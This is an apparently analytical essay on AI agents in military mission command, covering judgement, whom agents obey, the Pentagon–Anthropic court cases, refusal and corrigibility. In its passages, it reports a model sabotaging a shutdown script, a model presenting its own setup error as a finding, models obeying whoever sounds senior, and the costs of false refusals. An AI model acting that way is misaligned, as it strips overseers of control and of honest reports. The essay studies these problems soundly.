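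They support this with the example of a racist soldier who goes to war to kill members of a group he hates but kills only lawful targets. Most people would be reluctant to send him. A sociopath who felt nothing about killing would be more like a machine, and many people would be reluctant to send him too.

Much of this reluctance may come from disbelief that the racist would never harm a prisoner. In real life, he would sooner or later be guarding prisoners from the group he hates, and nobody would trust him with them. Commanders have a good practical reason to care about a soldier's motives, because those motives suggest how he is likely to behave when they conflict with the rules. Even if we could be certain that the racist would never harm a prisoner, we would probably still feel some unease, and the argument depends on that unease.

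Purves and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of this argument. A landmine that could tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the first would be choosing whom to kill. They add that its ability to spare children might outweigh the objection. In general, they think it counts strongly against autonomous weapons that they do not act for the right reasons, but that this could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people.

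Learning from examples does little to weaken this argument. Kutasov and colleagues found that models behaved better after training on the reasons for good conduct, which suggests that something like reasons affects what models do. But this finding will not persuade anyone who thinks that acting for a reason takes more than the right pattern of behaviour.

### Reckoning without commitment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that what learning systems do, which he called *reckoning*, falls short of judgement. He still thought them a real advance on earlier programs, which were built on the assumption that the world comes already divided into neat objects and categories.

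Smith held that anyone who judges is concerned with the world itself and not only with a picture of it. They treat the picture as something that can be wrong, and give it up when it fails. Doing this takes commitment, because the person must care whether they have got things right. AI systems process their pictures with great skill, but nothing matters to them, so they do not hold the pictures to account. (The philosopher John Haugeland, whose work Smith built on, had complained that computers don't give a damn.)

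A recent failure closely fits this description. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models real work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. It had an accurate record of what the runs returned but did not check whether its own set-up was the cause.

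People make this mistake too, and may care a great deal when they do. Smith's argument also needs a link between caring and checking, and this part is less secure. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome would affect them personally. A captain who will be first across the river has a motive to measure its depth. But a bored inspector can check a bridge thoroughly out of habit, and a frightened captain can see enemies who aren't there. If developers can train the habit of checking directly, an agent might check thoroughly without caring about the outcome.

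Smith could answer that a trained habit covers only the kinds of error its trainers anticipated, while someone who cares will keep looking for new ones. That may be true, and it implies that agents should do much worse than people when their understanding of a situation is wrong in an unfamiliar way. Experiments could test this.

### Prediction by machines, judgement by people

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) takes its argument from economics. According to Georgia Tech's summary, it divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action. Machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raised the demand for ink. People use data and judgement with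 prediction, so these become more valuable too. In war, however, data are often poor and people disagree about goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies which rely more on AI will also depend more on people.

A calculation shows what judgement means here. Suppose a perfect forecaster tells the captain that storming the bridge has a 60 per cent chance of getting the brigade across tonight, with 12 casualties, and that using the ford has a 40 per cent chance, with 2 casualties. Storming the bridge adds 20 percentage points to the chance of crossing and 10 casualties. It is the better choice only if a crossing tonight is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 casualties. The captain has to judge whether it is, because even a perfect forecast covers only the chances and the casualties.

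The premise that machines supply only prediction is harder to defend now than in 2022, because a machine can predict judgements. A model trained on records of how commanders weighed lives against time in hundreds of operations can estimate what this commander would say about the 50 casualties. The captain has to do much the same, since the task is to decide as the commander would. Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that such estimates need data too. War offers few comparable cases, and where commanders disagree, there may be no settled answer to predict. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of their argument, opens with Clausewitz's warning that a commander who has to fall back on talent will find himself outside any model of war.

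That reply is strong, but it applies to the captain's guess as well as the machine's. The remaining claim is that the commander has the authority to decide what a crossing is worth, and an agent that estimates that value correctly has still only estimated the commander's decision.

### What tests have found

The figures most favourable to machines come from a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base. According to War on the Rocks, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs were. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the forces available. Checking this is mostly calculation. A plan to storm the bridge and a plan to use the ford might both be viable, and the score would not help anyone choose between them.

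Before the two-week trial, the vendor had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form the software could use. Deciding what belongs in the spreadsheet is a large part of a planner's judgement, and people had already done it. Experienced operators then had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the plans unworkable. Still, more than half of the human planners' work failed a basic feasibility test, a poor result for people working under time pressure.

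*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to testing judgement. It measured how well AI models choose scientific experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided what to try and what to conclude, while a second AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful processor. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two attempting each problem under the same conditions and with the same second agent. The study compared the models with the best human attempt.

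Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half the computing time to do equally well. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight. The result is still striking against the best of several specialists, especially as each attempt cost about $282 for the model and about $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months.

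A captain who has one night to scout a river and must decide which stretch to try next faces a similar problem, but unlike the models, the captain gets no score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores available, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who lacked them too.

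The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance variation. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An officer needs the same skill to tell a real change in the enemy's behaviour from normal variation, such as a quiet night.

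TasteVal is also relevant to the common objection that machines which learn from the past cannot cope with anything new. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI can extend old patterns but cannot reason about a situation without precedent, as commanders must. They cite an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyber-attack with help from a tool running GPT-4o. Neither the tool nor the students raised Taiwan. The lead facilitator, who had seen earlier classes miss it too, pointed out the omission. The example shows the value of an experienced teacher, but it hardly shows a difference between people and machines. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None of these contained a truly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions.

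TasteVal does not test how well models choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

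The figure for human agreement needs as much care as the machine's. When the researchers first rated the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. It rose after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the ratings in which researchers felt strongly confident. It reached 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also does not establish who was right, because it compares the models' choices with experts' preferences and not with how the projects turned out. For a commander, the most useful finding may be that an hour's argument with a colleague can considerably improve an expert's judgement.

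Epoch AI tests models on ordinary professional work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and applies the standards it uses for employees. In October, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that involved judgement. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a chart too crowded to read, even though it had many samples of Epoch's style. Epoch had dropped a simpler chart-making task from the tests because the same model could usually do it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's general index of ability.

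Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and wisdom is being used again to describe such cases. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had claimed that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessors at making the right call when instructions leave room for interpretation. Anthropic is franker about its own model, reporting "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model overrated small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

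All of these tests are drawn from research and office work, where there is time to reconsider and a colleague can reject a bad chart before anyone else sees it. The tests are good evidence about whether an agent can pick out what matters, which a captain also needs to do, but poor evidence about how it would weigh lives.

### Three reports that agreed

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision of that kind. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and they had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

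No rule would obviously have saved him. He had checked one source against another, as any manual would advise, and they agreed. He needed to judge how much their agreement was worth. Suppose that enemy and friendly figures had seemed equally likely at first, and that each report was four times as likely if the figures were enemy. Three independent reports would make the odds that they were enemy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. But snipers who have heard that the enemy is close will expect to see the enemy, and gunners who have heard the snipers will expect it even more. If the second and third reports only repeated the first, the odds were still 4 to 1, which leaves a one in five chance of shooting at friends.

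Good judgement might also have meant asking where every other Ranger on the ridge was. Three platoons had landed there, and none of the reports covered this. Ramos also had to judge whether there was time to ask, with the enemy apparently closing in.

He concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers read the scene for intent and context, whereas a machine compares pixels with patterns it has learned. This argument from how machines work has the same gap as the argument about rules, because a process that sounds mindless when described in small steps may still produce good decisions. Whether it does so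 on a street in wartime has to be tested, and none of the tests above was run in conditions close to those.

His own story only partly supports him. A machine with the same three reports would quite possibly have been just as sure and fired sooner. But a trained officer with every advantage also fired, so the case cannot show that people reliably supply what the machine would have lacked. Other evidence also casts doubt on how reliable human judgement is. Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent in about half of their decisions at best. Kahneman and two co-authors reported in *Noise* (2021) that when underwriters at an insurance company independently priced the same cases, two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55 per cent, while the company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

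Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if an AI system had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, with a person still making the decision. But on that ridge, his reports did not contradict one another. The system could have helped only if it also had information that contradicted them, such as a live map of the other Rangers' positions, and someone would have had to judge beforehand that the system needed the map.

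## Whose orders count, and when to refuse them

A subordinate with good judgement will sometimes think the commander is wrong, and armies expect obedience even then. If the brigade commander knows about the mines and the ford and still orders the company to storm the bridge, the captain may argue but must attack if the order stands. An agent in the same position would need to know who can settle such a disagreement, and where that person's authority to do so ends.

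### Authority as a reason to act

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how authority works. In a 1975 book he imagined a soldier whose officer orders him to commandeer a tradesman's van. A friend gives the soldier good reasons to leave the van alone. The soldier admits the friend may be right but thinks the decision isn't his to make. He would, however, refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

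For Raz, the order gives the soldier an unusual kind of reason, one that does not depend on what the officer chose. An order to take a lorry instead would have given him just as good a reason to take the lorry. The order also replaces some of his other reasons, so he does not weigh it against the tradesman's loss, which was the officer's job to weigh.

An examiner can test whether an agent treats an order as a reason to act, or merely responds to it as a car responds to its brake pedal, by keeping the words the same and changing the sender. If "withdraw from the bridge" has the same effect whether it comes from the brigade commander or from a leaflet on the ground, the agent is reacting to the words alone. An agent that withdraws only for the commander, and can still explain why it would otherwise have stayed, is behaving much more like Raz's soldier.

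Raz also asked what entitles anyone to be obeyed. His usual answer was that one person has authority over another if the other will better follow the reasons that already apply to them by taking directions than by deciding alone. The brigade commander passes this test at the river because he or she hears from every company and can coordinate them.

Obeying an authority means going along with some of its mistakes. But Raz pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until somebody redoes the sum. Since subordinates can spot clear mistakes without redoing all of their superior's reasoning, they can refuse to follow them without defeating the point of having a superior.

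### How developers rank an agent's principals

A soldier takes orders through one chain of command, but an agent may have several principals: the company that trained it, the organisation that deployed it and the person giving it a task. OpenAI ranks them in what it also calls a "chain of command". In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, instructions from higher levels override those from lower ones. The right-hand column applies the levels to an army.

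| Level | Who sets it | Example at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Take no part in war crimes |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary it for different products | How to handle sensitive information |
| Developer | The organisation that builds the application | The army's standing rule against sending positions over an open channel |
| User | The person giving the task | The brigade commander's order to find a crossing |
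| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which users can change | The length and tone of reports |
| No authority | Documents, web pages and the output of tools | A captured note that reads "withdraw" |

The brigade commander is fairly low in this table, but an army's standing rules bind brigade commanders too. It is stranger that a commercial company occupies the top two levels. Under this ranking, a private and a colonel are also equals if both type into the same application, unless the army's own instructions distinguish them.

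Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses and others that build on Claude), then users, but Anthropic does not want this to be a strict hierarchy. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

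Anthropic says Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer, and follow reasonable instructions without being given the reasons. For example, an airline might tell its customer service agent not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline did not want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. But Anthropic concedes that Claude does not have a person's rights and freedoms, does not consent as a person does, cannot quit and is not paid. It uses the comparison to describe a standard of conduct, that of a conscientious professional, and does not claim that the usual terms of employment justify holding Claude to that standard.

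A soldier falls between the two cases. Soldiers cannot resign in the middle of a battle, and conscripts never agreed to serve, but both get paid and keep legal rights. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers only its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an army cannot assume that a model built for government ranks its principals in the same way.

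Models have not followed these rankings very reliably. Agents can mistake text they merely read for an order, and they struggle when two real principals disagree. In 2025 the IHEval benchmark tested models on nine kinds of task in which instructions from different levels sometimes conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion*, another 2025 study, found that six leading models often failed to put the higher-ranking instruction first, even when the conflict was only about formatting. Presenting an instruction as coming from a boss or an expert influenced the models more than its official level did, so an agent built on such a model might obey whoever sounds most senior.

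Training on such conflicts helps. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it raised the average score of GPT-5 mini, one of the company's smaller models, from about 84 to 94 per cent across 16 tests. These tests mostly use short exchanges with two or three levels of authority. A brigade has more levels, and its officers change posts and sometimes die during an operation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

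Nichols wrote in War on the Rocks that agents running on a vendor's servers "answer to units and to vendors, but only one can be the commander". In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a very similar issue.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration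 now calls the Secretary of Defense), gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A serious argument for his position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the practical argument that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A unit that has planned a raid around an agent could lose people if the agent refused halfway through.

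Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the limits came from what the company knew about how its models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Setting such limits is not giving orders to the military, just as a manufacturer that refuses to certify a bridge for tanks is not commanding the armoured brigade that wants to cross it, though the brigade would be foolish to ignore the refusal.

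Raz's test supports Anthropic on this point, since the company probably knew better than the Pentagon when its model would fail. The test gives less support to the limit on surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgement, and an AI company has no special authority to make it for the country, though it can still decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong.

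The two sides disagreed about how the limits would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, Anthropic would have been approving operations one by one, which is much closer to command than a limit agreed in advance. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

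Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage.

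On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas considered training Claude to refuse certain uses to be manipulation in itself, even when done with "noble intentions".

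The evidence of actual refusals was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence, Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the California case, the concern about an operation rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a contractor, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

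On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government has opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to sell Claude without limits or the Pentagon to buy it with them.

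The appeal ruling could affect every major AI developer, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation regardless of motive, then so does training a model to refuse to kill prisoners. The court did not consider such a case, and a Secretary of War would still have to decide that the refusal was a risk.

### What the White House ordered

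On 5 June, while both cases were still in progress, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that Nichols relies on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

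The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command". It defines the chain as the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". An AI vendor is not part of this chain, and neither is an AI agent, because the chain consists of individuals.

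The word "lawful" doesn't settle who should decide what is lawful. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, considers the laboratory, the executive, the courts and Congress, and argues for Congress. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of the memo's emphasis on human accountability but warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

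The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The public text is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) describes its other safeguards, including limits on where a weapon can operate and a way to terminate it. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a hurried revision could weaken these safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths.

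### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Soldiers cannot leave questions of lawfulness entirely to their superiors. American military law lets a court presume that an order is lawful, so soldiers disobey at their own risk. But obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

The best-known image of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli court. In October 1956, border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers, many of whom were on their way home from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. The police pleaded that they had followed orders. The court held that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it, which anyone whose heart is not corrupt can see.

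This duty covers what Raz called clear mistakes, but leaves out many large mistakes that are not clear. Suppose the brigade commander orders the company to shoot its prisoners because guarding them is slowing the crossing. The captain would know without a lawyer that this is murder. An order to shell the toll house with a family inside is much harder to judge. It may be lawful if enemy gunners are firing from the upper floor and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the commander may know about gunners the captain cannot see. The captain should report the family and ask about the order, but would often be wrong to assume it was a crime.

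### Whether to build refusal into agents

An agent could have the same duty, and the most important argument for giving it one is that refusal can prevent abuses of power. A person who wants to seize a country by force needs thousands of others to go along. In Moscow in August 1991, commanders of a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Anthropic argues in its constitution that if AI systems replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such plans used to require, an important check disappears. It wants Claude to supply that check by refusing to take part. Such refusals would also protect an army if someone stole a general's password and used it to give orders of this kind.

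But mistaken refusals could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and that an agent refuses 99 per cent of these and only 0.5 per cent of lawful orders. In a million orders, it would refuse 99 unlawful ones and about 5,000 lawful ones, so only about 2 per cent of its refusals would be justified. For half of them to be justified, it would have to refuse no more than about one lawful order in 10,000.

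How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after the agent refuses. If it pauses and sends the order to another officer for review, 5,000 false alarms in a million orders may be tolerable. If it is protecting a convoy from incoming missiles, a pause could kill everyone in it. An enemy who learned what makes the agent refuse could also trigger refusals on purpose, for instance by dressing gunners as medical staff.

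Another objection is that if the vendor trains the refusals, then in battle the army's agents will follow the vendor's reading of what counts as unlawful. Nichols has put off running one newer model because of the refusals vendors build in.

The vendor's influence is a good reason for governments to write the list of forbidden acts themselves, based on laws that already bind their soldiers, and to test whether an agent follows it. But a government that plans to abuse its power could then shorten the list. Refusal by agents is therefore a weaker check than refusal by people, because nobody can retrain a whole officer corps quickly.

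The remaining objection is about loss of control. An agent that can refuse a criminal order because of its own values might use the same ability to refuse a lawful order to stop. If its values are slightly wrong, every copy will share the fault.

### Refusing an order and resisting correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets those with authority over it correct, stop or change it. A corrigible agent need not obey every order. It could refuse to shoot the prisoners and still let the commander switch it off, as a conscientious objector may refuse to fight without resisting arrest. Anthropic asks the same of Claude, which may object and decline to take part but should not deceive its principals, sabotage their work or resist shutdown.

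Corrigibility does not come automatically, because an agent will achieve less of almost any goal if someone switches it off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would soon shut the computer down. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. That model is now old, but the result shows why developers do not take corrigibility for granted.

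"The Off-Switch Game", by the four researchers who devised the assistance game, examines when an agent would have a reason of its own to accept being stopped. In the game, an agent has a plan but does not know whether the plan would benefit the person it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it is not. Let *r* be the probability that the commander makes the right decision, whether the plan is good or bad. On average, the options are worth:

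- acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- waiting: *rpG* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*
- switching off: 0

If the commander never errs, *r* is 1 and waiting is worth *pG*. An agent with any doubt about its plan then does better by waiting, because the commander will stop the plan only when it is bad. If the commander can err, waiting beats acting when

*r*(1 − *p*)*L* > (1 − *r*)*pG*.

In words, the harm that the commander can be expected to prevent has to be greater than the good that the commander can be expected to block by mistake. (Waiting also has to be worth more than zero, or the agent should simply switch off.)

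Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 20. An agent that is 70 per cent sure of its plan should wait if the commander is right more than 54 per cent of the time. An agent that is 99 per cent sure should wait only if the commander is right more than 98 per cent of the time, which few commanders are. The surer an agent is of its plan, the less reason it has to wait, so the overconfident agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied would defer too little. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2018 that the incentive to defer can also disappear if the agent starts with a mistaken model of what people want.

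Anthropic does not want Claude to use a calculation like this to decide whether to accept a legitimate order to stop. It asks Claude to accept the order even when Claude is confident that it is wrong, and admits that this may sometimes lead to a worse result. In Raz's terms, the order replaces the agent's own estimate instead of being weighed against it. That seems right while nobody can check an agent's values well. But designers have to decide beforehand what counts as a safe stop, since a vehicle carrying a casualty, for example, should not halt in the open.

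Corrigibility also conflicts with the check on abuse of power, because whoever can correct an agent can train it not to refuse. Anthropic answers that corrections must come through legitimate channels. If someone steals the model, or if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not use deception or sabotage. This works only if the agent can recognise that its superiors have lost their legitimacy, which can be very hard even for generals during a coup.

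### Whether respect requires the ability to disobey

Nichols argues that a system can respect the chain of command only if it can choose to break it. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that agents can break rules, but few people would consider that a strength.

Respect also does not seem to require the ability to disobey. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in 1969 that suggest why. Suppose that, without the captain's knowledge, a surgeon has implanted a device that would force the captain to obey if he or she ever decided not to. The captain obeys every order out of respect for the commander's authority, so the device never operates. The captain's respect is real, even though he or she could not have disobeyed.

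Nichols could reply that the captain can still consider disobeying. This is a more plausible requirement, and it fits Raz's account, in which the soldier understands the case for leaving the van alone and sets it aside. But the requirement concerns how an agent treats an order, and an army can meet it without giving the agent any power to disobey. An agent that cannot fire until an officer turns a key may respect the officer's authority just as much as one that can fire without the key.

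A subordinate must, however, be able to disobey unlawful orders. A captain who refuses a brigade commander's order to shoot prisoners does not break the chain of command as NSPM-11 defines it, because that chain exists to accomplish lawful objectives. To this extent, Nichols is right that respecting the chain can require the ability to disobey someone in it.

The White House probably just wanted systems that people can steer, monitor and correct. Its memorandum calls for these, and nothing in it requires an agent to be able to refuse an order. If the Pentagon wants agents that will refuse orders to shoot prisoners, the overdue update to Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place to require it.

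## What a commander's trust rests on

A commander eventually has to send a subordinate out of sight. The strategist Ben Jensen told a panel in 2019 that at one level mission command "really is a management of trust", C4ISRNET reported. People talk about trusting both captains and machinery, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone leaves us open to betrayal, whereas mere reliance can only end in disappointment. If an alarm clock fails to ring, its owner may be late and annoyed but has not been betrayed. In her view, the difference is that when we trust people, we rely on their good will, which a clock does not have.

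Other philosophers disagree about the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes "risk-assessment" views, on which trusting someone means thinking it fairly safe to rely on them, for whatever reason. In that sense a commander could trust an agent as fully as a human captain. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep their relationship with us. The encyclopedia objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that they will stay and he can daydream about them. They can rely on him, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's view has difficulties too, since we often trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that they feel good will towards us.

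Writers on military machines usually use "trust" to mean reliance. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have this kind of confidence in a machine but, like Bunker, they do not think the two can have mutual trust, which grows out of shared experience and common belief.

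### Whether the agent has to trust the commander

A captain has to trust the commander, because a captain who expects blame will keep to the letter of the order and hide bad news. An agent has no career to protect, so it doesn't need that trust. Training can still make it behave like a frightened captain if graders mark down honest reports of failure, but better grading fixes this without the agent having to trust anyone. Mission command with agents can therefore probably work without the subordinate's trust in the commander.

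Good will is harder to do without, because it covers situations that nobody foresaw. Unlike an alarm clock, which is reliable at one thing, a captain who wants the brigade to get across will do something sensible about a washed-out road, even if the commander has never seen this captain deal with one. A commander needs to be able to rely on subordinates well beyond what he or she has seen them do. An agent firmly committed to the commander's purpose would meet that need, whether or not anyone could properly call its failure a betrayal, but it is difficult to find out whether an agent has that commitment.

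### What a few observations of a person reveal

The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes trust in a military unit as a shared confidence that leaders and teams gain or lose every day. Yet a brigade commander may watch a new captain on only three exercises before sending the captain's company across a river. That would be reckless if the commander knew nothing else about the captain.

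The commander also knows a lot about people. Having been tired, bored and frightened, he or she can guess how a captain who stayed calm on a night exercise will cope with a real operation at night. This knowledge transfers poorly to agents. They don't get tired, but one may lose an order when it condenses its memory, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did, and experience with soldiers doesn't prepare a commander for that failure. Studies that Hepworth and colleagues cite found that a robot's performance affects people's trust in it more than anything about the people or their surroundings. An impressive demonstration is therefore likely to make people trust an agent more than they should.

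Common training also helps a commander trust a subordinate. The commander went to the same schools as the captain, so the commander can infer more from the captain's qualification than the certificate states. Ceder reports in Military Times that Army Cyber Command gives every agent the same work role as a human and trains it to master that role as the Army trains people. But a soldier who passes a course also brings twenty years of ordinary life to the job, while an agent brings whatever its developer's training gave it, most of which the Army cannot inspect. If the developer then replaces the model, the qualification applies only to the old one.

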